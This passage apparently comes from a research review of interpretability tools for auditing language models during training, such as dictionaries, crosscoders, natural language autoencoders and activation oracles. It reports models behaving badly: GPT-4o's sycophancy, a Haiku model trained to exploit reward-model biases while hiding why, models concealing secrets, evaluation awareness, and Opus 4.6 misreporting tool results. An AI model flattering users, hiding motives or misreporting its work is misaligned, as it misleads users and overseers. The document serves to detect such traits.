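The likely cause was a combination of changes OpenAI had made, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they may have weakened the main reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. An auditor who searched after each separate experiment could have missed a trait that appeared only in the combined model.

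### A habit that lasted several releases

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and other mythical creatures unusually often, a habit that came to light in 2026 and that hardly anyone would have listed in advance. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* cites OpenAI's figure of a 175% rise in uses of "goblin" after GPT-5.1 launched. The habit came from ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, for which a reward signal had accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures. A feedback loop in training then spread the habit to other modes.

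Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that OpenAI first linked the habit to its cause only after GPT-5.4, when the company and some users noticed a bigger rise in goblin mentions. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. But OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains that GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the root cause. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had the Nerdy personality.

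The habit was mostly harmless, and counting words was enough to measure it once someone suspected it. The delay is worrying because it let the habit carry over into another model. An average can also hide a trait concentrated in one mode. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so the average Nerdy response had about 78 times as many as the average response in other modes. Readings taken on neutral prompts to the default assistant would have missed the mode where the habit was strongest, and a dictionary search of the same prompts could have missed it too.

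### What a second search can miss

Searching again with a new dictionary may still miss a trait, because the features a dictionary learns depend partly on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) fitted dictionaries to the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They paired the features of two dictionaries one to one, and counted a pair as shared if the two encoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and the two decoder directions did too.

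Dictionaries of 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features between training runs, compared with 42% for dictionaries of 32,768 features on Pythia-160M, a much smaller model. Training more dictionaries increased the overlap slowly. With nine, about 35% of the features in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight. The features that fired least often were the least likely to recur. Many unshared features had accurate descriptions, so each run evidently missed some interpretable features that another run would have found.

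Smaller dictionaries can agree with each other much better. Shi and colleagues cite a pair with 3,072 features each, in which 94% of the features in one had a close match in the other. But small dictionaries miss some features. In the same line of work, researchers cut a smaller dictionary's reconstruction error by about 10% by adding features from a larger dictionary that had no close match in the smaller one. A small dictionary may also merge concepts that often occur together. When Anthropic found no feature for grader awareness in Mythos Preview, it suspected that its dictionary's size was the reason.

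The disagreement between seeds may be less serious than it looks. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* compares 96 dictionaries of GPT-2 activations and finds that unstable features, which rarely recur, are mostly about the surface of the text. The word "substring" appears in 38.9% of their descriptions, compared with 11.3% for stable features, which nearly always recur. Switching off unstable features barely affected reconstruction, even when the researchers removed four of them for every stable one. As a group, the unstable features covered much the same region of activation space in each run, so different seeds often seem to divide one region in different ways.

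This is reassuring about broad character traits, which look more like the stable group, but less so about rare traits. Unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. An auditor also reads the names of individual features, not of regions.

A dictionary can reach good reconstruction before its features become reproducible. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million tokens, but for one design on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of features strictly matched the reference. At 50 million tokens, 29% did. An auditor who refits a dictionary on little data to save money could get one that reconstructs well but suggests a largely different set of candidates.

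### How absorption hides a growing trait

A dictionary can also contain the right feature and still hide a change in it, because of absorption. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that the sparsity penalty rewards this when one concept is a special case of another. Suppose that $w_1$ is the direction for flattery and $w_2$, at right angles to it, is the direction for whatever is particular to praising a business plan. Praise for a business plan is always flattery, so its activation is $w_1 + w_2$, while other flattery gives just $w_1$. A two-feature dictionary can use the encoder directions $u_1, u_2$ and decoder columns $v_1, v_2$:

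$$u_1 = w_1 - \delta w_2, \quad u_2 = w_2, \qquad v_1 = w_1, \quad v_2 = w_2 + \delta w_1.$$

Here $\delta$ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). On praise for a business plan, the flattery feature has strength $1 - \delta$ and the narrow feature has strength 1. The reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)\,w_1 + (w_2 + \delta w_1) = w_1 + w_2,$$

which is perfect for every $\delta$. But the sum of the strengths falls from 2 to 1 as $\delta$ rises, so training that penalises this sum favours full absorption. If the decoder columns must have length one, the narrow feature's strength has to grow to compensate, but the sum still falls from 2 to about 1.41.

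At full absorption, the flattery feature does not activate when the model praises a business plan. If further training made the model praise every business plan effusively, a search that ranks features by their increase would put the narrow feature near the top but show no increase in the flattery feature. A language model might name the narrow feature "business plans", and the auditor could reasonably dismiss it as a change of topic.

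It is unclear how often this happens to character traits. Shi and colleagues report average absorption rates of up to about 35% in trained dictionaries, with higher rates in wider and sparser ones, but their tests covered only the first letters of words. In this example, a contrastive direction for flattery would register the change because it has no other feature to compete with, but that helps only if flattery is already on the list.

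### The odds over a long training run

A small calculation with invented rates shows how these risks add up. Suppose training has 20 stages, and each has a 5% chance of adding one trait that isn't on the list. The chance of at least one such trait is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%.$$

Now suppose each new trait gets one search, which catches it 60% of the time. Each stage then has a $0.05 \times 0.4 = 2\%$ chance of adding a trait that the search misses, and the chance of missing at least one is

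$$1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 33\%.$$

Searching has cut the risk roughly in half. Searching each stage a second time, with the same success rate, would cut the risk to about 15%.

These calculations assume that the stages are independent and that each search succeeds or fails independently, but neither assumption is very realistic. A flawed reward that stays in use for several stages can produce several related traits. Searches can also fail for the same reason. If a trait has no feature in the dictionary, searching twice with that dictionary leaves the risk at 33%. The second search is more useful if the auditor uses a dictionary with a different seed or size, or a method that doesn't use a dictionary.

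### Searching only for what changed

Most of a model stays much the same from one stage to the next, so an auditor can save effort by looking only for differences. OpenAI's toxic-persona study and Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 audit did this by running one dictionary on two versions of a model. That can't reveal a concept for which the dictionary has no feature. A crosscoder, fitted to both versions at once, computes one sparse code $z$ from the pair of activations and rebuilds each activation with a separate decoder:

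$$\hat{h}^{\text{old}} = W^{\text{old}} z, \qquad \hat{h}^{\text{new}} = W^{\text{new}} z.$$

Each feature $i$ therefore has two decoder columns, $w_i^{\text{old}}$ and $w_i^{\text{new}}$, and their relative length suggests where it belongs:

$$r_i = \frac{\lVert w_i^{\text{new}} \rVert}{\lVert w_i^{\text{old}} \rVert + \lVert w_i^{\text{new}} \rVert}.$$

A value near 0.5 means that both versions use the feature, while a value near 1 suggests that the feature is new.

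That suggestion is often wrong in the original design, which used an L1 penalty. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and found 3,176 features that seemed exclusive to the chat version. Most of them were artefacts. If a concept is weaker in the old model, the penalty can shrink its column for that model to zero even though the concept is still there. The crosscoder can also rebuild the old model's version of a concept from other features, which makes a shared concept look new. In some cases it had learned two features with identical directions, one apparently exclusive to each model.

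Minder and colleagues checked whether a supposedly new feature was really new by measuring how much it helped reconstruct the old model's activations. A feature that helps as much with the old model as with the new one isn't new. They also replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features across a batch of text. This removed most of the artefacts. The chat-specific features they found included one for false information and several for different triggers of refusal.

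Crosscoders can also miss real differences. A shared feature reduces the reconstruction error for both models, so training favours shared features over exclusive ones. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, counter this by reserving part of the dictionary for each model. Features in a reserved part can't help reconstruct the other model's activations. In a synthetic test with known answers, this recovered more of the exclusive concepts but usually produced more false positives. The method also works on models with different architectures.

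They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B and found a Qwen feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism, but earlier work had led them to expect such features. A feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text is better evidence that the method can discover unknown differences, since they hadn't known about that one beforehand. They acknowledge that most of the features the method marks as exclusive don't correspond to meaningful behavioural differences, and they recommend using the method as a first screen. Across five runs with different seeds or sizes of the reserved part, the Communist Party feature appeared every time and the American exceptionalism feature four times. Narrower features, such as one for Hong Kong's status, appeared in only two or three runs.

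Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), a summary of this research, suggests that such a tool might have flagged GPT-4o's sycophancy before release. It might have, but two results in the paper itself give reason for doubt. First, an update to GPT-4o is a further-trained version of the same model, and preliminary tests of the method on such pairs turned up "mirror features", apparently duplicates like the ones Minder and colleagues found. Second, when the researchers compared Llama's persona vector for sycophancy with all 131,072 of the crosscoder's features, the highest cosine similarity was 0.38. Sycophancy may therefore be spread over several features, and an auditor might not recognise any of them. The low similarity isn't conclusive, though, because the persona vector may also include other things, such as a cheerful tone.

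### A crosscoder for small changes

Delta-Crosscoder is aimed at the comparison an auditor of checkpoints needs, between a model and a fine-tuned copy. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, point out that narrow fine-tuning may change activations only slightly, so features for the change do little to reduce the reconstruction error and seldom win a place in the sparse code. They add a term to the training loss that rewards predicting the difference itself:

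$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \big\lVert (h^{\text{new}} - h^{\text{old}}) - (W^{\text{new}} - W^{\text{old}})\, z_\Delta \big\rVert_2^2.$$

The code $z_\Delta$ is $z$ with the shared features set to zero, so only the remaining 80% of the dictionary's features can account for the difference. The researchers also include each model's responses to ordinary prompts and run both models on all of these responses. This reveals differences in how the models answer without anyone having to guess what has changed.

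They tested the method on ten fine-tuned models with between 1 and 9 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts or a secret word, and others had become misaligned after training on bad advice. For each model, they examined only the three features with the most extreme relative lengths. At least one of the three controlled the trained behaviour in all ten models, compared with six models for the best earlier crosscoder. When they compared a model with an identical copy, every relative length stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method didn't produce false differences.

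This is the strongest evidence that a targeted search can work with very little reading, but the test was easier than a real audit. The researchers already knew what each model had learned when they judged whether a feature controlled it. What the models had learned may also have been unusually easy to detect. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that models trained on one narrow subject show signs of it even in the first few tokens of unrelated text. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed these signs. Real post-training covers many subjects at once, so a new trait may leave a fainter trace among many legitimate changes.

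### When to search

The evidence so far is about how to search. The triggers below are suggestions, and none of the experiments described here tested them as rules for when to search.

The simplest schedule is to search after every training stage, and again on the final model once the developer has combined all the changes. The auditor should include prompts for each personality or product mode, since a new trait may begin in just one.

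An auditor could also search when $\Delta_{\perp}$, the part of the activation change that the listed directions don't explain, is unusually long. A short list leaves most of the change unexplained even in harmless training, so a high unexplained share means little by itself. The auditor needs to compare the length of $\Delta_{\perp}$ with its length in earlier harmless runs of the same kind and duration. Nghiem and colleagues' alarm based on the total size of the change missed about a quarter of dangerous checkpoints, so a short $\Delta_{\perp}$ isn't a reason to cancel a scheduled search.

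Behaviour that the readings didn't predict is another reason to search. Judge models might detect a rise in flattery while the sycophancy reading stays flat, or testers might say that a model feels off but be unable to explain why. OpenAI has committed to blocking launches based on qualitative signals like these, even when its A/B tests look good. OpenAI's researchers also found the toxic persona by starting from a problem they had noticed. But this approach depends on someone noticing the behaviour, which took several releases in the case of the goblins.

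Searching at every stage doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem, and the compute required may be manageable. Kassem and colleagues trained each crosscoder on about 200 million tokens. For the hypothetical model of 100 billion parameters, running both versions on that much text would take about $5 \times 10^{19}$ operations. Twenty such searches would take about $1.1 \times 10^{21}$, roughly as much as fitting one dictionary of 65,536 features. The largest model they tested had 9 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether 200 million tokens would be enough for a model with 100 billion.

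## Other search methods and the dispute over the expense of dictionaries

A dictionary's value depends on which other searches the auditor has already run. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of containing a serious trait that nobody has listed, and a dictionary would reveal such a trait 60% of the time. Used alone, the dictionary has a 6% chance of finding one. If searches that need less compute would have caught three-quarters of the same cases, the chance that the dictionary adds anything falls to 1.5%. In the comparison above, where the loss to be avoided was a repeated post-training run, the break-even probability was about 2% for the small dictionary and 16% for the large one. With these invented rates, the small dictionary justifies its compute only if the auditor has no good alternative, and the large one doesn't justify its compute in either case.

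### Turning activations into text and back

A dictionary returns features that someone has to name. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool that returns sentences instead. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, and both start as copies of the model under study. The activation verbalizer receives an activation $h$ in place of one token of its prompt and writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. The activation reconstructor reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average of

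$$\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert_2^2, \qquad z \sim \mathrm{AV}(\cdot \mid h),$$

where AV is the verbalizer and AR the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller error.

This objective does not require readable English, so the researchers first trained both parts on short summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of the text leading up to each activation. They later penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from that style. The finished NLAs explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered this figure only slightly, so the descriptions probably did not rely on a private code between the two parts.

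The reconstructor can also turn edited text into a direction. For the couplet whose first line ends with "grab it", the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, reconstructed both versions and took the difference. Steering with this direction worked about half the time, and the new rhyme was usually "mouse" or "house". In principle, an auditor could use this method to turn a discovered trait into a direction without generating contrasting responses, but the researchers tested these directions only for steering.

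The audit of Claude Opus 4.6 shows what unprompted descriptions can add. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and even before the user brought up vodka. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language, and they found such examples. Hardly anyone would have put this cause on a list of things to check. However, the strange replies were already visible before the NLA helped explain them.

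### A contest with dictionaries

The same researchers compared NLAs with dictionaries on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had a hidden motive. Its training data included invented documents about an Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the models that score responses during training. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these biases, such as by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide why. An auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to discover that the model was knowingly exploiting the biases.

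Anthropic's research summary *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with an NLA but no access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time. Agents without an NLA succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Dictionaries did not reliably help in any configuration.

This is the most direct evidence against dictionaries as a search tool, though the comparison favoured the NLA in one respect. The researchers trained both tools on generic text but started the NLA from the misaligned model, whose weights already contained knowledge of the fictional study. In earlier work on the same hidden motive, agents succeeded with a dictionary trained on data that included the invented documents.

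Agents won by finding the root cause, but an auditor who wants to add unlisted traits to a monitor needs the individual habits at least as much as the motive behind them. The dictionary did reveal individual habits, such as the chocolate, and NLAs did not significantly increase the number of habits that agents found. The success rates are therefore weaker evidence about trait discovery than they appear. Success also depended on the layer, since NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model did not surface the reward-model motive at all.

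### Descriptions that are partly false

NLA descriptions contain many false statements, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that further training did not make these rarer. For example, one description generated for a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred on neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a single claim was true.

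An auditor can check claims about the text against the text itself, but claims about what the model suspects or intends are harder to check. The researchers therefore changed the situation and watched whether the descriptions changed too. More realistic test prompts tended to reduce signs of evaluation awareness in the descriptions, and steering towards or away from such awareness changed the descriptions in the expected direction. These results support using NLAs to compare conditions, but not to estimate how strongly a model believes it is in a test.

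The verbalizer is a full language model, so it can infer things that the activation does not contain. A dictionary's encoder is much simpler, so reading the activation with it carries less risk of confabulation. But the language model that names the features can still describe a pattern that isn't there, as annotators did with random directions in BERT.

### Asking questions instead

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) train a model, the oracle, to answer questions about activations. The training is supervised and uses about a million examples with known answers, including questions about a system prompt, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests to predict nearby tokens. An auditor inserts a model's activations into the oracle's prompt and asks, for instance, whether that model is hiding something.

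On three groups of models that conceal secrets, the oracles beat all the earlier methods that use model internals. For the models that hide what they have inferred about the user's gender, the best earlier method used a dictionary, so that test compared oracles directly with dictionaries. In all three cases, however, the researchers knew what kind of secret to ask about. Another test was closer to open discovery. The researchers gave the oracle the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's, and asked it to describe what was happening in the text. An auditing agent using the oracle's answers could typically identify the subject of the fine-tuning, such as risky financial advice.

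Later tests were less encouraging. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, classified 49.4% of the answers in one test as vague or generic. They also collected identical phrases from conversations where a maths problem was complete and from ones where it lacked information. The oracle's answers should have differed if it were reading the model's state, but it gave the same classification in 53 of 54 cases. Oracles can often reconstruct the text near an activation and answer from that, so their answers can seem to describe the model's state when they only reflect the text.

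Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, improved the training data and used activations from several layers. Their oracles gave more specific answers but still hallucinated frequently. On a task with a secret word, keeping only answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3% but discarded about four-fifths of the cases.

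For discovery, the main difference between an oracle and an NLA is that the oracle must be asked a question. An auditor who asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian has already guessed an answer, which the oracle may simply confirm. An open question avoids this, but the oracle still has to generalise from training on questions that researchers could answer. Bauer and colleagues expect NLA training to become the better foundation for oracles. The evidence so far is mixed, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple token prediction was often competitive and took less compute.

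### Activation differences

After fine-tuning, an auditor can skip the learned tool and subtract. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* runs 10,000 unrelated texts through the old and new models and computes, for each of the first five token positions $j$,

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{new}}_{n,j} - h^{\text{old}}_{n,j}\right).$$

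Two methods turn the difference into readable text. The first inserts the difference into a prompt that normally makes the model repeat a word, then records which words the model predicts. The second uses the difference to steer the new model. One test model had acquired a preference for cats through training only on number sequences. When it was steered this way and prompted for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about cat coffee.

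An agent with these results identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models, and did over 30 times better on specific details. The method can therefore find a trait nobody had named, with almost no compute. But as discussed earlier, mixing in ordinary text mostly removes the signal. The average is also a single vector, so if post-training makes a model more concise, better at code and slightly more flattering, it combines all three changes, and the other two may hide the flattery. A dictionary can in principle give each change its own feature.

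### Principal components of many personas

*The Assistant Axis* looks for structure in a long list of personas. Besides the 240 traits described earlier, it extracts vectors for 275 roles, from editor to ghost, with 1,200 responses per role. In a principal component analysis of the role vectors, 4 to 19 components explained 70% of the variation, depending on the model.

In all three models tested, the leading component ranged from fantastical characters, such as bards, to roles like evaluator and consultant. It seemed to measure how closely the model resembled its default assistant, a property not on the list of roles. The researchers then built a contrastive direction for it by subtracting the average role vector from the default assistant's activation. Readings along this direction fell in therapy-like conversations and discussions about AI consciousness. When role prompts moved the reading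 further from the assistant, the model tended to give harmful answers more often.

This is close to the proposed division of labour without a dictionary. An unsupervised method suggested the trait, and a contrastive direction tracked it, though over the turns of a conversation instead of training checkpoints. The limit is mathematical. Every component has the form

$$u = \sum_i c_i\,(v_i - \bar{v}),$$

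where the $v_i$ are the role vectors and $\bar{v}$ is their mean. If a trait's direction is perpendicular to all the differences in brackets, no component can reveal it. The method can find an unnamed combination of listed personas, but not something wholly outside them. The researchers themselves suspect that their list misses some dimensions of persona, and they found the later components harder to interpret.

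### Looking for strange behaviour

The simplest alternative uses transcripts instead of activations. One model holds many varied conversations with the target model, and another reads the transcripts and reports anything surprising. This method needs no list of traits, and it reports behaviour that people can recognise.

Several of the best examples of interpretability began with behaviour seen in a model's outputs. Automated behavioural auditing first found Opus 4.6's habit of ignoring surprising tool results, including the case where it reported 491 instead of 492. Researchers then used an NLA and dictionary features to explain the habit. The Russian replies were also visible in the output. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) reports that his team at Google DeepMind found "a lot of weird stuff" by reading training transcripts from Gemini 3.

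Conversation works less well when a model conceals something or when the right prompt is rare. Agents limited to conversation did badly in the Haiku contest and in the fine-tuning experiments. But simple tricks can work surprisingly well. In one of the three secret-keeping tests, the best method that didn't use the model's internals was to let the model continue a user message beginning "The secret is", and it outperformed activation oracles.

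The table puts the methods on one scale for the hypothetical model of 100 billion parameters, using the same chip as before.

| Method | Can it return a trait nobody named? | Chip-hours | Direct comparison with a dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large dictionary | Yes, if it has a suitable feature | 6,400 | – |
| NLA | Yes, in words that may be wrong | 2,100, plus use | Better at finding a hidden motive |
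| Activation oracle | Sometimes, with an open question | 130 | Better at finding a concealed gender |
| Components of 275 roles | Only combinations of listed roles | 50 | None |
| Activation differences | Yes, but several changes may blend | Under 1, plus an agent | None |
| 1,000 audit conversations | Yes, if the prompts elicit it | 2 | Adding a dictionary did not reliably help |

The NLA figure is scaled up from the 576 chip-hours that reinforcement learning took on a 27-billion-parameter model, and excludes the initial training on summaries. The oracle figure is scaled up from 90 chip-hours on a 70-billion-parameter model. Both are based on the crude assumption that time grows in proportion to model size. The estimate for conversations is based on the assumptions that each has 5,000 tokens and that the auditor and judge are as large as the target.

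### What the laboratories say

Google DeepMind's team gave dictionary research lower priority in March 2025, partly because of a test by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues of whether dictionary features could detect harmful requests disguised by unfamiliar jailbreaks. They expected a probe with only a few features to generalise better by ignoring accidental patterns, but ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, while a single feature could not fit even the training data. Probes with about 20 features fitted it but did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Fine-tuning the dictionaries on chat data closed only about half the gap.

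The team did not consider this result decisive by itself. It argued that several groups had now looked for practical advantages and found few, which would be strange if dictionaries were a major advance. It also thought the field had probably invested too much in them. But it kept dictionaries for "exploratory debugging", having used them to find misleading formatting differences in its own data.

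By December 2025, Nanda distinguished more sharply between the two uses of dictionaries. He called them "pretty great" for suggesting hypotheses that researchers didn't expect, but said they perform worse than steering vectors and linear probes when the concept is already known. His main example of useful interpretability was the suppression of evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which he credited to subtracting a simple difference between prompts. Dictionaries played a larger part in Anthropic's own account, where 10 of the 14 directions tested were dictionary features.

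In June 2026, Anthropic, which still uses dictionaries, described them as a valuable tool for characterising safety-relevant behaviour but called studying transcripts through their features "unwieldy". With 128 features active on each token, a 500-token reply yields 64,000 feature activations, whereas a turn-averaged dictionary with the same sparsity yields 128. Turn-averaging is therefore part of Anthropic's answer to this problem, along with the NLAs it published a month earlier.

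Peng and colleagues argue that discovery alone justifies work on dictionaries. Much of their evidence comes from dictionaries fitted to ordinary text data, such as headlines, and fitting these doesn't require collecting activations from a large model under audit. Their evidence therefore supports the method more strongly than it supports training a million-feature dictionary on a frontier model.

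### What remains in dispute

Nanda, Anthropic, and Peng and colleagues disagree less about dictionaries than they appear to. All of them see a use for dictionaries in finding the unexpected, but they differ over how much that use is worth. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that someone could accept their distinction and still think that most important problems involve known concepts. The sycophantic update to GPT-4o would support that view, since OpenAI already knew about sycophancy.

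Nobody in this dispute reports how often dictionaries find traits that other methods miss. The Haiku contest concerns only one hidden motive, and laboratory audits rarely report what each tool found first. A better experiment would plant several unlisted traits in a set of models, give separate teams different tools, and count the traits that only the dictionary team found. It would also need to include traits acquired in broad post-training, because narrow fine-tuning makes simple subtraction look unusually effective.

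An auditor looking for leads can tolerate gaps in coverage, but a developer who wants to say that its model has no harmful unlisted trait needs far fewer gaps. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that dictionaries recovered only 9% of the true features in a synthetic test where those features were known. Smith and colleagues doubt that a real model has one true set of concepts to recover. NLAs don't solve the coverage problem, because a model may hold information that it can't put into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour.

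Who bears the expense also depends on whether the model is open. For some open models, an outside auditor can download a dictionary, an NLA or an activation oracle, and then mainly needs time to read and check the results. For a closed model, the developer has to pay, and outsiders can't build the tools without access to the model's activations. Smith and colleagues suggest accepting somewhat worse dictionaries in return for a lower initial cost.

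A developer's choice between a dictionary and an NLA depends on how much text it wants to examine. Writing 500 tokens about every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take the hypothetical model about 0.7 chip-hours. The 4,300 chip-hours saved by training an NLA instead of a large dictionary would be enough for about 6,000 such transcripts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think NLAs take too much compute to run on every token during reinforcement learning, where dictionaries and linear probes might still be practical. A developer that wants to investigate a few hundred strange transcripts can do without a dictionary, but one that wants to search millions for unlisted traits has a better reason to train one.
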